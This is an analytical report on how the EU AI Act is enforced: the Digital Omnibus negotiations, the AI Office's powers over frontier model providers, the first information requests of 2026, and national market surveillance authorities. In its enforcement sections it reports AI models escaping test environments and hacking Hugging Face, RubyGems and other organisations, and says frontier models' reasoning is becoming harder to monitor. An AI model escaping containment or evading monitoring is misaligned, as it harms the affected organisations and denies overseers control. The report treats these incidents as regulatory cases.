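Governments had a strong incentive to pass the Omnibus quickly. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to meet them. Even governments that disagreed about supervision wanted the Omnibus to delay those requirements, so they had reason to settle. Some also tried to add their own priorities. Spain proposed new bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent. In written comments that the Council of the European Union circulated in March 2026, Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the Omnibus, while Finland opposed additions that might slow it down. The final law contains such a ban.

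The Commission wanted the AI Office to be the sole supervisor of roughly the same systems it covers today, which are those built on a provider's own model and those in very large platforms. The only exception was for products under EU safety legislation. The Commission's original wording, which the presidency marked up in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), left the Office's enforcement powers, including fines, to a later implementing act.

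National officials questioned the Commission about this on 15 December 2025. According to the slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission wanted 53 full-time staff for the AI Office, 15 of them redeployed, and estimated that member states would need 117 between them to do the same work. Officials also asked whether the Office would be independent enough. The Commission answered that the independence requirements for market surveillance authorities did not apply to the Office, because it would have the powers of such an authority without being one.

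Cyprus took over the Council presidency in January 2026 and soon produced a first compromise. According to the explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), the compromise changed the Office's role in two ways. National authorities would keep supervising AI in critical infrastructure, and the Act itself would set out the Office's enforcement powers. The draft also required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had reasonable grounds to suspect that a system broke the rules.

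Governments replied with 226 pages of comments and amendments. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes these as a sign that governments increasingly want to regain control over the most sensitive parts of the text.

In the second compromise, in mid-February, the presidency removed the Office's duty to open proceedings by replacing "shall" with "may" in the English draft. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers of Artificial Intelligence Office* reported that the Office would now have only the "possibility" of starting an investigation. The presidency's explanatory note, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), described the new limits on the Office and the larger role for national authorities, but not this change.

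Changing the duty to open proceedings into an option matters because the Office would be the only authority able to act. Under the duty, a government could have asked the Court of Justice to rule that the Office had unlawfully ignored evidence, but that case would be much harder to win with an option. However, a regulator with few staff needs some freedom to choose its cases, and a duty to open proceedings on every reasonable suspicion could tie it up in minor ones.

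Austria objected to the new wording in its comments, which the Council of the European Union collected with those of 20 other governments. It pointed out that market surveillance authorities must take corrective measures when they find a breach, whether or not they have opened an investigation, so it thought an optional investigation did not fit the EU's product rules. Austria also strongly opposed moving supervision to the Office, so it was asking for a smaller mandate with firmer duties.

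The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps the wording that the Office "may" open an investigation, but requires it to adopt a decision stating any breach it finds. National authorities also gained the power to ask the Office to assess a case when they have well-founded reasons to suspect a breach. The Office must announce within four months whether it will act or give its reasons for not acting. If it declines, the national authority cannot take over the case.

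Several other requests from the February comments match provisions in the final text, although the documents do not show which comment led to which change.

| Government | Request in February 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Leave AI in the financial sector with existing supervisors | Exempts certain systems provided by financial institutions |
| Netherlands | Limit the Office to the duties of providers | Covers organisations that use a system only if they also provide it or belong to the same company group |
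| Poland | Involve national authorities when enforcement reaches public-sector AI | Requires the national authority to assist the Office |
| Slovakia | Let national authorities raise concerns on their own initiative | Lets them ask the Office to assess a suspected breach |
| Estonia | Limit the Office to cross-border cases | Contains no such limit |
| Ireland | Let the Office act on very large platforms only where the home authority has not | Gives the Office exclusive responsibility |

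Governments had more success asking for an exception or a right to be involved than challenging the Office's exclusive responsibility. A binding proposal can evidently survive a lot of opposition if its drafters narrow its scope, but each exception leaves another group of systems under 27 separate authorities.

### Germany's industrial exemptions

The hardest dispute in the final talks was over AI in products such as machinery, medical devices and toys, rather than over the AI Office. Germany wanted to move this AI out of the AI Act's main requirements and into the rules for each industry, arguing that manufacturers faced double obligations and legal uncertainty. Siemens made a similar complaint, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly backed looser rules for industrial AI. Germany's position had changed considerably since the previous autumn, when it defended the Act's structure in the non-paper.

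Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain opposed the plan, writing that it would produce deregulation instead of simplification, according to a Politico report relayed by the Croatian news site tportal. Diplomats told Politico that Greece, Portugal, Romania and Latvia supported the six. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator, warned that the plan could break up the single framework.

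The ten states contain about 132 million people, or 29% of the EU's population. To block the law, they needed either three more states or about 26 million more people. Poland alone could have closed the population gap. Without another large state, the ten depended on Parliament to resist Germany's request in the trilogue. Germany could not have blocked the Omnibus alone either, and if it had helped block it, it would have had to explain to its own manufacturers why the August deadline still applied.

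Negotiators had expected to finish in late April, but disagreement over these products delayed them, according to an analysis on Mondaq. Their early May deal gave Germany part of what it wanted. Machinery moved to the industry-specific rules, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to those rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stayed under the AI Act. For products that stay, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it can relax the Act's requirements because other EU legislation already gives equal protection.

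The ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May and, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, authorised the presidency to write to Parliament. In such a letter, the presidency normally promises that the Council will accept the text if Parliament adopts it unchanged. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), nine days before the deadline.

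A new law on frontier AI would probably lack this kind of pressure. The Omnibus relieved companies of a burden that was about to arrive, so if it had failed, they would have faced that burden from a known date. If a law that adds duties fails, existing rules stay in place, so its opponents can wait.

### Why governments resist central supervision

In the February comments that the Council of the European Union collected, member states gave several reasons for resistance, including a wish to keep control over their own public institutions. Poland feared that the Commission could gain access to the personal data of millions of people by supervising AI in public institutions. The Netherlands did not want AI Office inspectors to investigate on government premises. Austria argued that only an independent national authority should see the inner workings of the police, border services and courts.

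Governments also protect industries based in their territory. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, whose authorities supervise some of their activities for the whole EU. Ireland complained that the Omnibus undermined this country-of-origin principle. It first wanted to see whether the division of work under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had succeeded.

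Germany also did not want the AI Office to displace experienced financial supervisors. It thought it arbitrary to choose a supervisor by who had developed the model rather than by how risky the system was. Two companies selling equally risky recruitment software could answer to different supervisors because only one had trained the model behind its software.

Budgets matter too, but centralisation saves less than it appears to. The 117 posts in the Commission's estimate amount to about four per member state, and national authorities would still need staff to supervise the systems left to them. Sweden worried that the AI Office's requests for help could disrupt its authorities' work, and asked for a right to refuse them under defined conditions.

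The same interests appear in the 2026 dispute over ESMA, the securities agency whose short-selling power the Court upheld. In May the finance ministers of Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands proposed that ESMA gradually take over supervision of important securities depositories and clearing houses, according to The Irish Times. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and manage the risk that one of them fails to pay. ESMA would also directly supervise the most significant crypto-asset service providers. Ireland and Luxembourg, both with large financial sectors, feared that companies and funds would move to Paris to be near ESMA.

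The six states contain about 70% of the EU's population, so under the usual Council voting rules the other 21 could not block the plan by population even if they all voted together. To block it by number of states, Ireland and Luxembourg would need 11 more governments. The six would need nine more to pass it, which may help explain why they offered a phased transfer, a continuing role for national authorities and ESMA staff who work alongside national supervisors. These concessions are larger than those the AI Office's sceptics obtained, but a transfer in finance also takes more away, because national authorities already supervise the financial companies in question, whereas much of the AI Office's new work had barely begun anywhere.

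Resistance to central supervision is reasonable where local or specialist knowledge matters more than knowledge of the model. A financial supervisor already understands how a bank lends money, while the AI Office would have to learn it. The Office may also lack the staff it needs. In November 2025 Besliu reported that it had no head of its safety unit and no chief scientific adviser, and that low pay and slow recruitment made it hard to attract specialists. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of Parliament, thought that centralisation could help against the biggest AI companies but that the Office was not independent enough of the Commission's wider political aims.

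The Dutch comment identified a more basic weakness, which is that a national authority cannot intervene, even when it suspects a breach, if the AI Office has exclusive responsibility and decides not to pursue the case. The final text requires the Office to explain itself within four months, but the national authority still cannot intervene.

National supervision of a frontier developer would waste scarce expertise if several authorities examined the same model, because each would need people who could test it. The developer could also exploit their disagreements. If one home authority acted for everyone, its government would have an economic reason to be lenient with a large employer, while people in other countries would bear much of the risk. The Commission's staffing estimate is also evidence against national supervision, though the Commission was arguing for its own proposal.

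Some sceptical governments accepted part of this argument. Poland acknowledged the technical and organisational advantages of central supervision. Germany generally opposed further centralisation but wanted the AI Office to oversee AI systems from developers of models with systemic risk, except systems in products covered by EU safety legislation. Most objections concerned banks, courts, police forces and other users of AI, and are much weaker against a law confined to frontier developers. Such a law could also address the Dutch objection by letting a national authority act if the AI Office does not act within a fixed period.

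## The Commission's direct powers over model providers

The AI Act already places developers of frontier models under the kind of central supervision that governments resisted for banks, courts and police forces. Chapter V sets out the developers' duties, and later chapters give the Commission the powers to enforce them.

### What providers must do

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free, open-source models need not prepare the technical documentation or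 the information for other companies, unless the model presents systemic risk. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

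The Act does not specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk it may accept. Most large developers follow the voluntary Code of Practice, which also leaves many of these choices to them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) includes an example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Another provider could count refusals as failures and report a lower capability for an equally dangerous model. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which providers make such judgements, so that officials can compare them.

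### From a suspicion to a fine

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose new model may be able to break into power-grid software, has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year. The Commission's powers under Article 88 are exclusive, so a national authority that needs them for its own work can only ask the Commission to use them. A company that has built a product on the model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry.

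The Scientific Panel can prompt an investigation by issuing a qualified alert under Article 90. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons for suspicion. The Commission must inform the AI Board before it uses its powers to follow up an alert, so governments hear about the case early through their representatives on the Board. However, the Board has no vote on whether the Commission pursues the case.

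The Commission will usually begin with a request for information under Article 91. It can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because without reliable information the AI Office cannot tell whether a provider meets its obligations.

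Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It may do this when the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, and ask for the source code.

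Before August 2026 the Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, The Next Web reported. Article 92 obliges companies to give access, but it cannot remove obstacles that a foreign government creates. US export controls had delayed European testing of Mythos by months, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Commission can fine a developer only if its failure to give access was intentional or negligent, and a developer would argue that it was neither if US law forbade access.

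Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with Article 53, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A national intelligence service's test of the model against the power grid could therefore prompt an evaluation but not replace one. The AI Office may talk to the developer before asking for a measure, and if the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

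Although Article 93 uses the word "request", Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that does not comply. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaching its duties under the Act, for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the example, with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the limit only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

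The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the fine could be far below the maximum. Even the maximum equals about eleven days of the developer's turnover. Losing the European market would probably hurt more. If the developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, withdrawing all its models there would cost it €4 billion a year in revenue.

### The systems that Article 75 assigns to the AI Office

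The powers described so far concern models, whereas Article 75 deals with AI systems. The original Act let the AI Office supervise a system if its provider had also developed the underlying model. The Digital Omnibus made that responsibility exclusive and widened it, with exceptions.

| AI system | Supervisor under the amended Article 75 |
|---|---|
| Built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group | AI Office |
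| Is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Built on another company's model, outside those platforms | National authority |
| Part of a product under EU safety legislation | National authority |
| Certain systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts | National authority |
| Certain systems that financial institutions provide | National authority |

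The exceptions apply even when a system would otherwise meet the conditions for oversight by the AI Office. For example, a bank that trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring system on it might still answer to its national supervisor. Separately, the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for AI systems that the EU's own institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

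The AI Office has investigative powers over these systems that Articles 91 and 92 do not give it over models. According to Mondaq, a new Article 75a lets it inspect a provider's premises and interview people there. It can also choose between a simple request for information, which the provider may ignore, and a formal decision that requires an answer. A provider that answers a simple request can still be fined if its reply is incorrect or misleading. If a company's chatbot and the model behind it both raise concerns, the Office can send inspectors to look into the chatbot but must examine the model through documents and technical access.

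### Enforcement since August 2026

These powers took effect on 2 August, when the Commission already had a case to consider. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies had told the Commission before going public. One official added that the Commission might follow up more formally.

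The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. The Commission must therefore have sent at least most of them earlier that week.

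In one set of requests, on safety, the Commission asked developers of advanced models how they protected their models against attack and monitored them after release, and whether independent experts evaluated them. In the other set, it asked companies for a summary of their training data and an explanation of how they complied with copyright law. These companies had neither published the summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

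The Commission did not publish the names of the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv about the requests without naming any company (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, AFP named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients in a report that Boursorama carried, *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*

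In November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the safety questions and that the AI Office was studying their replies. On 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI had reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to check than before.

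Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She thought that companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report an incident in May in which its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

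Press accounts disagree about whether the Commission sent another request between August and November. Virkkunen spoke about the enforcement work at a summit in Dublin in mid-October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) connected her remarks to new requests about the hacks. But she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the subjects of the August requests. KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, which fits one general request in August and one about the incidents in November. It dates the companies' replies to 24 November.

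In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had therefore used only its Article 91 power to request information from the two companies. It had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine against any provider. ENISA got access to Mythos after months of negotiation with Anthropic, not through the use of these powers.

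### Models that a company has not released

If the Commission opens proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the AI Act did not apply to their tests. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Its eighth paragraph excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Such activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 2 also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

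Many lawyers read this text literally. Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that the Act generally does not cover models for internal research and tests before release, so it may not cover incidents in a test environment either. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation centred on concepts such as "placing on the market", and that experts have not agreed how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, said that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and asked for new rules on liability.

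The Commission disagrees, but has given at least two versions of its position. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. A Commission official gave a narrower account in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier took a position between the two, telling AFP that the Commission could enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase", but only after a loss of control that affected the internal market.

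In the Hugging Face case, if the duties last for the model's whole life cycle, OpenAI had to assess the risk of an escape before it began the test, and the Commission can ask whether it did so properly. If the Act applies only after an escape, a breach by OpenAI is harder to identify, because the careless decisions probably came earlier. The Commission could still examine how quickly OpenAI contained and reported the incident. Bloomberg's sources seem to favour the life-cycle version, since they accepted that the Act exempts research but thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

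The Act's wording gives the Commission some support. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's "development", which would be an odd choice if the duty began only at release. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions but cannot override them, providers should evaluate these models before first placing them on the market and take measures throughout their life cycle. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, and it would be strange for the Act to require dangerous tests but not cover whether the company conducts them safely. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported the July incidents to the AI Office, although a cautious company might do that without accepting that the law required it.

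But the exclusion in Article 2 applies to the whole Act, and legislators could easily have written an exception for models with systemic risk. One recital also weakens the Commission's case, since it excludes models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping, although it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The sentence on testing in real-world conditions may not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system outside a laboratory, and OpenAI never intended its models to leave the laboratory.

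The argument is easier if a model was already on sale. The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models in the breach was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI had already released Sol in the EU, it could hardly describe a later test of it as pre-release activity. If a company puts a model on sale later, the Commission could look back at how the company managed risks during development. The gap is largest for a model that a company uses only internally. Under Article 2, it is doubtful that the company even counts as the provider of such a model, however much damage the model could do.

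The available remedies also suit released models better than unreleased ones. Under Article 93 the Commission can restrict a model's sale, but this has no effect on a model that isn't for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can respond to an incident by saying that it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggested that regulators specify the safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider has solved its safety problems. The Commission could try to request such a safeguard to reduce systemic risk, but it would first need an evaluation, and the developer could dispute whether the Act covered an unreleased model.

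Anthropic's case also involved an outside contractor, the testing company Irregular. KultureGeek reports that a configuration error at Irregular had given the model a real internet connection instead of a simulated one. Chapter V places duties on the model's provider but not on its testers, so the Commission would have to show that Anthropic had failed to check its contractor's work.

No court has ruled on any of this. A decision against OpenAI or Anthropic would give the Court of Justice a chance to settle the scope of Article 2. If the companies won, only an amendment could bring internal testing clearly within the Act's scope.

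### Staff, speed and political pressure

The AI Office would have to handle such a case with few specialists. Estimates of its total staff range from about 125, in AFP's October report, to about 145, from a Commission official quoted in Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis*. McNeil's (2026) *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* reports that the Commission had announced 38 additional people at the end of July, so the two counts probably cover different groups of staff. The more important figure is the number who work on the most powerful models, which the researcher Théophile Touzet put at about 35, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. Dagens PS suggests that the work will probably need more than 150 people.

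The Office has filled one gap since 2025 by appointing Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. It can also call on the Scientific Panel, but its members are not full-time investigators.

Axel Voss, who worked on the AI Act in Parliament and belongs to the same German Christian Democratic party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, has criticised the pace of enforcement. He told Politico, in comments relayed by Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen*, that enforcement was not where it should be and that the Commission's whole way of working was unsuited to rapid change. He also thought the Commission had been wrong to neglect liability for harm caused by AI. Benifei, from the centre-left, told AFP that the AI Office needed political backing, operational independence and more technical staff.

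Responding to critics, Commission spokesperson Regnier told AFP that the rules are "fully fit for purpose". The Commission says they have already forced providers to give regulators information, although Regnier would not describe any of it. In September another spokesperson told reporters that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

The record partly supports both sides. The AI Office sent its first requests within about four weeks of gaining its powers, which is fast for a new regulator. But it did not send its formal questions about the incidents until 6 November, more than three months after the companies had disclosed them. If KultureGeek has the date of the replies right, the companies took only 18 days to answer. Informal talks had filled some of the interval, but they were less useful than a formal request because the Commission cannot fine a company under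 Article 101 for an incomplete answer in such talks.

Relations with the United States may also slow the Commission down. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different digital law, as Tech Policy Press reported, and President Donald Trump threatened the EU with tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. Tariffs would affect exporters in all 27 member states, so even governments with no formal role in a case against OpenAI would have reason to lobby the commissioners who decide it.

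Some campaigners want the Commission to go further regardless. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to back every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, now a co-chair of the Advisory Forum, warned in Dagens PS against spending all the Office's resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act also covers other risks, including threats to fundamental rights. The Office has about 35 specialists, so each inquiry into an escaped agent leaves fewer people to examine those other risks.

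The open letter also asked the EU to develop the capacity to check what providers report, such as their computing power use and test results. This may not require a new law, because Article 92 already allows the AI Office to test a model itself when a provider's answers are not enough. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

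## What national authorities decide, and what happens when they are late

The AI Office can test a frontier model, but national authorities, rather than the AI Office, usually supervise the hospital, bank or recruitment firm that builds on one. Governments had to appoint these authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline.

### What the Act leaves to governments

Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A state with several market surveillance authorities must name one as its single point of contact. Governments are otherwise largely free to choose their authorities. Pinto (2025) points out in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that the Act's recitals refer to each state's own "organisational characteristics and needs". Other articles narrow the choice in a few fields. The authority that already checks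 medical devices normally checks the AI in them, and financial supervisors normally oversee AI in lending. A data protection authority or a similarly independent body must oversee systems for the police and border services.

Article 70, as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources. The staff must collectively understand AI, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights and product safety. The Act sets no minimum number of posts, but every two years governments must report to the Commission on whether resources are adequate. Roberto Viola, whose Commission department includes the AI Office, wrote to governments asking for a full list of authorities and the scope of each one's powers.

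According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, an authority can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. It must also accept complaints from anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach.

Governments write their own penalty rules, but Article 99 sets the maximum fines. Breaking one of the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For most other breaches the limit is €15 million or 3%, and for giving authorities false information it is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. Governments also decide to what extent their authorities can fine public bodies, so a city council could be fined for using a banned system in one member state but not in another.

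### How one state's ban can spread to the others

Suppose in 2028 a Danish company sells recruitment software in ten member states, and the Dutch data protection authority suspects the software ranks women below equally qualified men. Under Article 79, the authority first evaluates whether the software meets the Act's requirements. Because the risk concerns fundamental rights, it must also involve the national bodies that protect them. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the software within at most 15 working days. If the problem extends beyond the Netherlands, the authority must also tell the Commission and the other governments. The company must make the correction everywhere in the EU.

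If the company does not do enough, the Dutch authority must provisionally restrict or ban the software in the Netherlands. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states of this measure, describing the breach, the risk and the company's arguments.

Other market surveillance authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the law treats the Dutch measure as justified without requiring a vote, and authorities in all the other member states must take appropriate action against the software in their own markets.

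If the Danish authority objects, the dispute goes to the Commission under Article 81. The Commission consults the Dutch authority and the company, and must decide within six months of the original notification. If it upholds the measure, every member state, including Denmark, must act against the software. If it does not, the Netherlands must lift the measure. When the breach results from a faulty technical standard, the Commission must also start a review of that standard.

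The procedure is faster for practices that the Act bans outright. Authorities then have 30 days to object, and the Commission has 60 days from the notification to decide.

Article 80 covers providers that avoid the high-risk requirements by classifying their own systems as low-risk. The Act allows this in certain cases, for instance if a recruitment program only sorts applications by date. A national authority can review the classification, order the provider to meet the requirements and fine it if it misclassified the system to get around them. If the provider still does not comply, the authority can restrict the system and notify the other authorities, as in the Dutch example. Under Article 82, it can also act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

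Under these rules, a lenient home authority can object to another state's measure but cannot veto it, so it cannot protect a company for long. However, the procedure depends on every state having an authority. A government without one cannot open a case or object to another state's, and it has nobody to take the software off its market. Contested cases are also slow. The Danish software could stay on sale in the other nine countries for more than six months after the Dutch finding, unless their authorities acted sooner.

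### One authority or many

The Dutch government published a draft law on AI supervision on 20 April 2026. According to Mondaq, the draft assigns supervision to eight existing regulators and creates no new body. The data protection authority would handle banned practices, transparency duties and most high-risk uses, through a unit separate from its privacy work. Two financial regulators would supervise AI in their sector. Five inspectorates (digital infrastructure, transport, health care, consumer products and labour) would supervise AI in the products they already check. The data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate would coordinate the others, and all eight would have to agree on protocols for sharing information and for interpreting the Act's key terms consistently.

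Finland's government proposed a similar division in May 2025, with the transport and communications agency, Traficom, as coordinator. The main difference is who decides on large fines. Mondaq reports that each Finnish authority could impose fines of up to €100,000, while a new Sanctions Board would decide on larger ones. A bank and a toy manufacturer accused of serious breaches would therefore face the same board. In the Netherlands, different regulators would handle the two cases, each able to impose the maximum fine, and the regulators' practices could diverge despite the protocols.

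Spain has instead set up a dedicated agency, AESIA, to lead the work. A single lead agency can bring scarce AI specialists together, and a company that sells the same software to several industries knows whom to ask. But the agency has to learn how banks and hospitals work, which the Dutch regulators already know. Ireland is trying to combine the two models. *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight*, published by Mondaq, describes fifteen authorities and a central office that would give them access to technical experts.

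Most governments have preferred existing regulators. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies in the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It classes 67% of the countries as federated, meaning several regulators share the work, and about 27% as centralised. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a far higher count, presumably because it includes many more existing product inspectorates.

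The two categories overlap a good deal. Cabas Arráiz classes the Netherlands as centralised, although its draft law names eight authorities. He also classes Germany as centralised, although its draft law makes the network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the main authority but leaves sector regulators in charge of their own fields, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The single point of contact makes such arrangements easier for outsiders. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*, Germany's is the only contact that the Commission and counterpart bodies in other states have to deal with.

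The lead bodies also have very different backgrounds. On the Commission's list, the contact point is a cybersecurity agency in Italy, a consumer protection body in Latvia, a telecoms regulator in Lithuania and a data protection commission in Luxembourg. These bodies will probably notice different faults in similar products, and one may ignore a fault that another treats as urgent. This problem is familiar from data protection law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that officials saw the contact points and stronger EU-level coordination as the main remedies, but did not expect a quick solution.

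### Who has met the deadline

A week before the deadline, Pinto found that 13 governments had not announced which authorities they would designate and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. Shortly after the deadline, ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* counted seven states that had appointed a regulator, namely Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. In September 2025, a coalition of 31 civil society organisations called for urgent action in EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation on track* and complained that the Commission was cheering on the governments that missed their deadlines.

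In April 2026, the Commission's list named contact points for only eight member states and left the entries for the other 19 blank. Five of the eight designations were final, and three, including that of Spain's AESIA, still awaited formal adoption. The list lags behind national decisions, however. Cabas Arráiz found that national laws and government decisions named some authorities that did not yet appear on the Commission's websites.

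In November 2026 Politico reported that 16 states had missed the deadline, according to *Ευρώπη* (2026), an article on the Greek business site Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen an authority. The Commission confirmed that ten other governments had made only provisional choices that still needed formal approval. That left 11 states with final designations, up from five on the April list. The April list is too old to verify the November figures, but its entries for all six states Politico named were blank.

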